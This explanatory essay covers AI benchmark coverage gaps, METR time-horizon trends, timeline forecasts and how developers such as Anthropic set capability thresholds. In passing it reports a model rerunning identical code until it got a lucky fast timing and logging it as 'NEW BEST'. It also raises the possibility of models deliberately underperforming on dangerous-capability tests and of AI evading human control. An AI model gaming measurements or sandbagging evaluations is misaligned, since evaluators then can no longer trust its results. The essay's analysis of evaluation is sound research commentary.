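"I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" is an easy request for a relative, who knows which medicine is meant and roughly where it is. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave this request to a humanoid robot in a kitchen it had not seen before. OpenAI's Astra chose among ready-made skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. It found the medicine, which was out of view, using stored images of what the robot had seen earlier. The demonstration shows that this is possible but provides no success rate.

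Goals at work can be much vaguer. If a director tells a manager to "sort out the Leeds branch", an answer key can't list the many good responses. The marker also has to decide whether a model that asks three questions before starting is being sensible or avoiding the job. Hudson found only two benchmarks for "developing objectives and strategies", a version of GDPval and the American bar exam, and both give the test-taker a goal someone else chose.

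The best evidence so far is probably the GDPval experiment with shortened prompts, in which GPT-5 did worse when it had to work out the missing context. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers lack the uncertainty real people have about what they want, so simulations can't help much here.

### Judgement and taste

A picture editor may have twelve good photographs of a flood and room for one on the front page. Competent editors will disagree, so there is no single correct choice. A tester could still measure how often a model picks the same photograph as an editor, and compare that with how often two editors agree. If editors agree with one another 40% of the time, a model that agrees with them 40% of the time is doing as well as a colleague would. This test is expensive because it needs several editors to judge every item.

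The largest existing attempt to measure taste is Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The votes show which models write answers that people like, which is a different skill from choosing well among other people's work. In Hudson's mapping, 22 benchmarks cover "judging the qualities of objects, services, or people", but nine of them are again versions of MMLU.

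### Languages and cultures

A health worker in northern Nigeria needs a short voice message in Hausa that will persuade a grandmother to let her grandchild be vaccinated. Marking the message requires someone who is fluent in Hausa and knows what would sound disrespectful to a grandmother there, and few AI laboratories employ such a person.

Hudson's catalogue has plenty of multilingual tests, but many are exams in another language, including several multilingual versions of MMLU and one of GSM8K. MMLU has questions about American history and law, which are still about America when translated into Swahili. INCLUDE is less tied to America because it uses questions from local exams, though that still favours what schools teach. Global PIQA is probably the best attempt to get away from exams. It asks about everyday practical situations, and speakers of the languages wrote the questions. But the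 model only has to choose between two answers. That makes the test much easier to mark, but very different from an everyday task such as writing a message to a grandmother.

### Untested, weak and lastingly weak

The two mappings are good evidence that many domains are untested, but they don't measure how well models would do there. A lack of negotiation tests, for example, doesn't show that models are bad at negotiation or will stay bad at it. Researchers would have to test models to show that they are weak, and keep testing them as they improve to show that the weakness lasts.

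AI can do better than experts expect in domains that the usual benchmarks don't test, such as job interviews. In an experiment described in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report that the people hired were no less productive. They think the AI did well because its interviews were more consistent and brought out more useful information.

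The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI did worse in some ways. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI's interviews, that applicants found it less natural, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review its interviews. An interview is also more structured than most conversations at work. Still, it would have been wrong to infer from the lack of a benchmark that AI was weak at this job.

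In other untested domains the weakness is real, as the laundry results show. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found another example in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, when they tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written version. With the robot, they often misunderstood what was around them, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so 30% isn't an estimate of what would happen in real homes. The comparison between the two versions is still fair, because only the form of the test changed.

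The evidence that AI is weak at dealing with people is mixed. Wang and colleagues analysed recordings of agents at work and found that they did better at self-contained tasks than at coordinating with others. However, those agents used older models, and the interview experiment is evidence against this weakness.

### How long a gap lasts

Robot control is the only omitted domain here with good data over time, and those data should make people cautious about calling any weakness permanent. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index and finds no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. In the next three months, the leading system's odds of outscoring a rival rose 21-fold.

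Other tests show the same sudden improvement. Astra scored 41.2% on Ember-0, more than double the 19.6% that GPT-6 Astra had scored two months earlier. One of its successes was unfolding a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of challenges for humanoids admits that he "wildly underestimated" what simple robots with cameras could do.

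There are reasons to doubt that a gap in negotiation or nursing would close as quickly. Physical work is hard, but its results are often easy to check, such as whether a dish is in the rack. A developer can therefore train a model in a simulated kitchen with automatic rewards, as with mathematics. Playground suspects that the leading developers have trained their models specifically for robots. Across 21 language models, skill with robots closely follows skill at coding, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above what its coding scores predict. On Playground's scale, that difference multiplies its odds of beating a given rival by about nine.

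*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI had promoted GPT-6 Astra for using computers and making 3D models, and that people later discovered it was also good with robot arms. Playground can't confirm from public results that special training explains this skill, and such training may not be the whole explanation. If the skill came partly from learning to make 3D models, a model can improve in a domain before anyone has built a popular test for it.

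There is no equivalent of the simulated kitchen for calming a frightened patient. A model could play the patient, but Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Better models may therefore still not give developers a realistic person to train against. This makes it plausible that weaknesses in dealing with people will last longer than weaknesses in handling objects, though nobody yet has the scores over time to prove it.

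### Are the omissions tolerable?

Defenders of the usual tests can point out that most kinds of work involve software. Lawyers, managers and nurses all spend part of the day at a computer, so a model that can write and operate software can already help with part of their jobs. The argument extends to physical work because models control robots largely by writing code. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, predicts that AI agents may soon be able to use any robot as a tool, but warns that these agents are slow to respond and may be less reliable than conventional robotic systems. If coding skill carries over this widely, a coding benchmark is evidence of much more than coding ability.

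The defenders can also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that the 43 benchmarks concentrate on programming but cover 35 of the 41 activities in the catalogue (85.4%). On this reading, the benchmarks already include nearly everything people do at work, and only the proportions are wrong.

The figure can't support that conclusion, because an activity counts as covered as soon as one task matches it. A benchmark with 9,966 tasks that involve working with computers and 34 that each involve a different other activity would also cover 35 of the 41 activities, but its score would depend almost entirely on computer work. The categories are also so broad that getting information from a website and getting it from a frightened witness are the same activity in O\*NET. Hudson used the same 41 activities with different benchmarks and a different matching method, and found that only 24 were covered.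 Even by the more generous method, the benchmarks reach only 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%).

The argument about software is stronger but also has limits. A model that writes a perfect program for a hospital's staff rota hasn't shown that it can tell an exhausted nurse she has to work at Christmas, which may be the harder part of the manager's job. Wang and colleagues accept that software can speed up many kinds of work, but say that general programming tests miss much of what is particular to each field. The robot results fit this view. Coding skill predicts fairly well which models will be better with robots, but even the models that code best couldn't load a washing machine.

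How much these omissions matter depends on what someone wants to know. A software company choosing a coding assistant loses little if nobody has tested the models on household chores or in Hausa. The gaps are serious, though, for a claim that a system is generally capable, and those in management and law are the hardest to excuse. Models have taken lawyers' exams, but agent benchmarks contain very little of the work that lawyers do after passing them. Most of that work is done with documents on a computer, so it could be tested without physical equipment such as a robot.

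## How the choice of domains changes forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress extend the trend in past test scores. That trend covers only the domains tested, so a predicted date that is right for programming may be years too early for nursing or management. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and nearly all the tasks behind it involve software.

### METR's time horizon

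*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It uses 170 automatically marked tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. The researchers timed professionals on most of the tasks, for a total of 2,529 hours, and estimated times for the rest.

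Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times. If t is the time a person needs for a task, the model's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

This is close to the item response formula, with human working time in place of an estimated difficulty. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is its time horizon. The slope β shows how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and averages about 0.6. At that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It would succeed at 80% of tasks that take about 24 minutes.

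The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Progress has since been faster. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier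 AI Models* and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That is 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling it would move a forecast date by about five months, whereas an error in the doubling time could move the date by years.

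The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans may not add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

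METR's task times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. When working on some of METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At that ratio, an experienced employee might finish a "two-hour task" in 7 to 24 minutes.

### Nine benchmarks compared

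In July 2025 METR applied the same idea to other domains in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* The researchers chose nine existing benchmarks for which they could find or estimate human times. Where they had only an overall score for each model, they assumed that β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full calculation. For Tesla's self-driving software, they instead based the horizon on how long the car drives between failures.

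| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests, science questions and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Not directly comparable | About 0.6 doublings a year |

In some domains, a time horizon makes little sense. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those figures would put the 50% time horizon at more than 1,000 minutes, which shows only that longer videos aren't much harder. In an older example from Epoch AI, a rough calculation based on chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, but that wouldn't have meant they could do a day's office work.

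METR's comparison is good evidence that rapid improvement isn't limited to its own software tasks, but weak evidence about the domains that the usual tests omit. Eight of its nine sources were benchmarks, which are nearly always cheap to run and score. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks hardly test.

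### Newer comparisons

AI scores on short computer tasks have risen quickly. People complete about 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, one of the benchmarks in METR's comparison. The best system scored just over 40% in spring 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic reported about 73% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a revised version. But a typical OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes, so matching people on these tasks is weak evidence that AI can do a full day's computer work.

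METR revised its tests in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

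Agents' success rates can differ widely even within AI research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If both kinds of task took people equally long and β were 0.6, the agents' horizon would be about 16 times longer for the checks than for the coding.

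In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of real tasks that AI can do. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on their internal work to calculate 80% time horizons, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times the figure from OpenAI's data for the same models, and 41 times the figure from Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, while the central estimate from OpenAI's data was about 12 minutes.

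The gap is probably real but may be much smaller than 33-fold. If OpenAI judged the length of its tasks by its own researchers' speed, the difference between insiders and contractors could explain much of it. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, the agents would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and the measured horizon would be about 2.2 times shorter. If 19% were impossible, it would be about 32 times shorter. Naam discusses this objection, which would affect a 50% horizon much less.

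### How long catching up takes

Suppose models have a time horizon of 100 minutes in software and two minutes in another domain. The second horizon is 50 times shorter, so it needs log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings to reach the present software level. That would take just under two years at four months per doubling, but more than nine years at Tesla's rate of about 20 months.

Software's horizon will keep growing in the meantime. If both horizons double every four months, the second domain will stay about two years behind. If the second domain's horizon doubles every 20 months instead, it will fall further behind each year, even though it is improving exponentially. The table shows how long each domain would take to reach a horizon of one working month.

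| Horizon today | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 20 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 6.6 | 2.2 years | 11 years |
| 2 minutes | 12.3 | 4.1 years | 20 years |

The choice of starting point changes the forecast by two years at the fast rate, while the choice of rate changes it by nine years or more from either starting point. Forecasters who want to know when AI will be able to do a neglected kind of work therefore most need repeated measurements of AI performance on that work, but they have hardly any for management and nursing.

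### One index, three sets of dates

A version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from August 2026 estimates four abilities for each AI model instead of one, and includes nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. The one-ability version couldn't rank people and models together sensibly, because most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy and score near chance on GPQA, while the reverse is true of many models. The one-ability version therefore excluded eight benchmarks that people find easy, including some on which people had the clearest advantage.

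In the four-ability version, each benchmark draws on the four abilities to different degrees, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named each ability after looking at which benchmarks depended on it most. They then extended the recent trend for three of them:

| Ability | Best models in late August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably ahead of every human group | Already passed |
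| Long tasks done as an agent | About level with skilled generalists | Ahead of expert committees by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Ahead of average adults, behind experts | Level with experts in spring 2027, ahead of top performers by mid-2028 |

The fourth ability, answering older exam-style questions, has no useful forecast because nobody had run the main benchmarks for it on recent models.

Someone who equates general ability with science would conclude that AI passed people some time ago, while someone who equates it with solving puzzles would not expect this until 2028. Even the science result depends on what the tests measure. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry, people with a doctorate in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, but the researchers say that scores on such tests depend more on breadth of recall than on the ability to do science.

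The exact dates are uncertain because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and many sets of abilities fit those scores about equally well. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, models were about to pass every group on long tasks but were still behind average adults on puzzles. The forecasts also predate the near-perfect ARC-AGI results of late 2026, so the dates for puzzles may be too late.

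### Tests inside the question

Some forecasting questions define general AI by a list of tests. Two well-known questions on the forecasting site Metaculus ask when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI system and a "general" one. Each requires a single system to pass four tests, including a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a character.

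| Question | Test | Where AI stands |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a text-only Turing test good enough for the Loebner silver prize | Models have passed short versions; the contest last ran in 2019 |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on Winogrande, a test of common sense | GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023; developers now rarely report it |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | The mathematics is easy for current models; the training limit is hard to check |
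| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that models could do it |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound | Much harder than the five-minute version |
| General | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from instructions | Robots remain unreliable at fine work |
| General | Average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject | Models have passed the average; errors in the test may block the rest |
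| General | Solve 90% of interview-level problems in the programming benchmark APPS at the first attempt | Probably within reach; developers now report harder tests |

These lists were reasonable when written, but they can now give odd results. Aryo Gema and colleagues reported in 2024 that 57% of the virology questions they checked in MMLU had errors, so a model that knows virology perfectly could miss the 75% mark. The first question could also resolve late just because nobody runs Winogrande or the Loebner test.

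When a question requires AI to pass several tests, the forecast date depends on the one that will take longest to pass. For the second question, that is probably assembling the model car. If the kit takes 200 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake in only 13% of attempts. A forecaster who expects rapid progress in mathematics but slow progress in robotics should therefore give a late date for this question.

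The forecast also depends on how strongly results on the tests are correlated. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of passing each of four tests by 2030. If the results are independent, the chance that it passes all four by then is about 6%. If one general ability determines all four results, the chance is 50%. People who believe in a strong general factor should therefore expect AI to pass all four sooner, even if they agree with everyone else about each test.

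In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) said 2047. The question leaves out robots but includes managers, teachers and negotiators. Because it doesn't rely on a fixed list of tests, it can't go out of date the way MMLU has, but deciding whether AI has reached that level would be much harder.

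### Why coding might be enough

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, forecasts much earlier dates. It argues that AI first has to become good enough at coding, and then at AI research, to speed up its own development. The faster research would then produce systems that can do everything else. On this view, forecasters can ignore nursing until AI research is automated, because earlier progress on it hardly affects the date.

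METR's software tasks are a sensible choice for this purpose. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, calling METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. The team has publicly graded and revised its forecasts. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

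*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) revised forecasts of when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought that the time horizon was doubling every four months rather than every 5.5, and that the horizon needed at 80% success was one year rather than three. The lower requirement shortens the forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months. No test result determines which requirement is right, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. Its forecasts began to use AI companies' revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

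The largest change came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which means progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

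Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use the same figure of 1.7. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. They now think a company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

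The estimate depends heavily on how METR measured difficulty. Under other assumptions, the index grew at between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it alone would have raised growth to between 1.1 and 2.5 times the old rate. Most of the tests in the index have clear goals and checkable results, so faster growth in the index doesn't necessarily mean that models are improving faster at judgement. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

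The Forecasting Research Institute asked about nearly the same breadth of work as the AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone, so definitions don't explain most of the gap between the 2050 and 2027 forecasts. The institute's panel answered in April and May, before METR's findings, but that can hardly explain a two-decade gap. The panel must also doubt that automated AI research would transform every other domain so quickly.

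### Why the last skills might decide

METR gives the opposing argument in its comparison of domains. The date when AI can do a whole job, even AI research, probably depends on the last skills it acquires. A research project needs someone to choose the question, design the experiment, write the code and interpret the result. If AI does only the coding, people still have to do the rest.

Suppose coding and running experiments take up 80% of a project, and AI makes that part 20 times as fast. The whole project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/20, or 0.24, of its original time, which makes it about four times as fast. Even if coding and experiments took no time at all, the project would be only five times as fast. Any further speedup would require AI to help with the remaining 20%, which may well consist of the judgement that AI lacked in METR's November tests.

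One of the AI Futures Project's November forecasts extrapolates "research taste", or skill at choosing good research, and gives a date in the second half of 2027 for full automation of AI research. OpenAI is more cautious in *Research acceleration* (2026). In September the company announced that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, and it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It also wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its measures of coding and experiments.

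Defenders of the coding-first argument can reply that AI doesn't have to replace every researcher before it affects other domains. A domain that is 50 times behind and doubles every 20 months would take more than nine years to catch up with today's software level. If AI research made that domain progress four times as fast, catching up would take less than two and a half years. Robot control improved suddenly in autumn 2026, which suggests that a neglected domain can speed up a great deal.

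How much faster AI research would help in another domain depends on what limits progress there. It could quickly improve a robot that practises in simulation, but it would help less with a teaching method if researchers have to wait a school year to see whether pupils learned more. Progress in coding and AI research is therefore a reasonable guide to when AI development will speed up, but a much less certain guide to when AI will be able to do every kind of office work.

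Researchers could test which side is right by timing people on tasks from lagging domains, such as negotiation and research judgement, and testing new models on the same tasks every three months. If the coding-first argument is right, progress in these domains should speed up soon after AI research does. If it continues at the old rate while scores on mathematics and code grow twice as fast, the skills AI acquires last will probably determine the date. A year might be enough to tell fast progress from slow, because a time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every 20 months grows by about half. AI companies could help by publishing their agents' success rates at each stage of research, including choosing what to study.

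## How the choice of domains changes safety thresholds

AI developers also use tests to decide how carefully to guard a model. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions or stronger protection against theft of the model. Someone must choose which abilities get a threshold and which tests show that a model has reached it. A poor choice can let a dangerous model go on sale without these safeguards or hold back a harmless one.

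### Which dangers have thresholds

The table compares the safety threshold frameworks of Anthropic (July 2026 version), OpenAI (April 2025) and Google DeepMind (September 2025).

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulating people on a large scale | No | No | Yes |
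| AI that sabotages or evades human control | Yes | Under study | Provisional |

The companies agree on setting safety thresholds for weapons and AI research, but on few other domains. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of domains in the same year that Google DeepMind added manipulation.

Ease of testing affects these lists, as it affects benchmarks. OpenAI sets a threshold for a danger only if it can measure the underlying ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that could automate research in any of several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons, but the company tests only AI research. Anthropic says it does this because AI is probably strongest in that field, faster AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers, and the field is "more tractable to assess".

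### How the EU decides that a model is general

The EU's AI Act starts with a model's generality rather than a particular danger. It places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it doesn't list those tasks. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

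This criterion doesn't involve a benchmark. A common estimate of the operations used in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, which gives

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23.

The Commission would normally count a new model of GPT-3's size and training as general, even if it scored no higher than GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU. It allows exceptions both for models that meet its criteria and for models that don't. For example, a large model that only transcribes speech doesn't count as general, even though it generates text, because its task is too narrow.

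The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and requires the provider to test it for dangers. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists four to test for: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer can't change the amount of computing by choosing different questions, which is a clear advantage over a benchmark score. But developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below any fixed threshold.

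### The logic of a rule-out test

An airline can turn down a trainee pilot who can't read the instruments, but a trainee who reads them perfectly may still be unable to fly. Developers use rule-out tests in the same way. A rule-out test is one that a model must fail for its developer to conclude that it lacks a dangerous capability. The argument runs:

1. Causing the harm requires a certain skill.
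2. A model with that skill would pass this test under these conditions.
3. The model failed the test.
4. So it lacks the skill, and can't cause the harm.

If the model passes, the argument doesn't establish whether the model could cause the harm. It has one skill that the harm requires, and it may or may not have the others.

The choice of domain matters most for the claim that the harm requires the skill. A model that can't invent a new kind of cyberattack might do just as much damage by carrying out old ones very quickly. The claim about test conditions can also be wrong, because a model may do badly when it lacks the right tools or deliberately underperforms. Testers may also use the wrong version of a model. Epoch AI found that some early comparisons of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used an earlier, much weaker version.

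Some invented numbers show how much these faults matter. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that dangerous models pass the test 95% of the time and harmless ones 20%. If the model fails, its chance of being dangerous falls to 0.7%. But if there is another route to the harm that the test doesn't cover, so that dangerous models pass only 60% of the time, a model that fails still has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous.

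In the original example, a pass raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 35%, so it is some evidence of danger. Once the test is saturated and harmless models also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 10%, so the developer learns nothing from it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had reached that point with AI research by April 2026, when it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Under its policy, the threshold for automated research would be crossed if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could dramatically accelerate AI progress, such as by doubling its pace.

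For earlier models, Anthropic had relied on a set of automatically marked research tasks. In one, Mythos Preview made a piece of low-level code run 399 times faster, and Anthropic considers a 300-fold improvement equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. In another, it made the training of a language model 52 times faster, when a fourfold gain would have matched four to eight hours of work. It scored 77.2% on a compiler-writing task, below the 40-hour mark of 90%. That shortfall is weak grounds for ruling out that the model has reached the threshold, because someone could plausibly transform AI research without those last few points on a compiler test. Anthropic said the tasks no longer provided evidence that its models were below the threshold, and didn't use them in its decision.

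Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of staff who had used the model every day and looked for work it could take over. After talking to them, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic published some examples of the model's failures. In one, after a job speeding up code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a fast measurement by chance, and recorded an unusually fast run as "NEW BEST". These failures involve judgement about evidence, which automatic tests rarely measure.

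Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. The sample is so small that, even if it was random, the share of all the company's researchers who thought the model was ready could be anywhere from under 1% to 27%.

### An index that bent upwards

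The third kind of evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The company drew one straight line through the scores of its older leading models and another through those of its newer ones, then divided the slope of the newer line by that of the older one. A ratio of 2 would mean capability was rising twice as fast as before.

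The measured speed-up ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on which of three models was used as the breakpoint. Anthropic's threshold is 2 times, so the choice of breakpoint alone determines whether the speed-up exceeds it. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's capability accurately, and Anthropic said the selection of benchmarks was its greatest uncertainty.

To allow for the effect of benchmark choice, Anthropic recalculated the scores 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This is a good check on whether a few odd benchmarks distort the result. It can't show what would happen if the pool contained different kinds of work, because every sample comes from tests Anthropic already tracks.

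Anthropic gave four reasons why the bend didn't mean that AI had doubled the pace of progress:

- It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they had made their advances without much help from AI.
- The slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so it can't show what Mythos Preview will contribute to later models.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also depends on computing power, so progress speeds up much less than productivity does.
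- When the company followed up early reports that the model had made major discoveries by itself, the contributions turned out to be smaller than they had seemed, or people had specified the approach.

The interviews are the strongest of these, but outsiders can't check them because the details are commercially sensitive. If the argument about timing is right, the slope isn't evidence either way about whether Mythos Preview speeds up research.

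The argument about productivity depends on how much a productivity gain speeds up progress, which is hard to measure. Anthropic estimated that AI would need to raise productivity roughly 40-fold, about ten times as much as it had, to double the speed of progress. If the speed of progress equals productivity raised to some power k, that estimate makes k about 0.19, and a fourfold productivity gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. If k were 0.5, the same gain would double the speed of progress.

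Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. The conclusion was probably right, since METR's estimate from October, six months and several models later, was still only about 1.7. Researchers reached it by watching the model fail at work that benchmarks leave out, rather than from benchmark results.

### METR's objections

METR had already examined this reasoning in Anthropic's *Risk Report* from February 2026. Anthropic concluded there was a "very low" risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. The main support for this rating was a survey of 16 employees.

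METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), whose reviewers had access to some unpublished material, agreed with the report's rating but not with the argument for it. In the employee survey, the lowest chance that respondents could give for the model replacing an entry-level researcher within three months was "<50%", so employees who thought the chance was 40% and those who thought it was zero would have given the same answer. The survey's title and wording also made clear which answer would rule the danger out. Five people first gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted that person as a "no".

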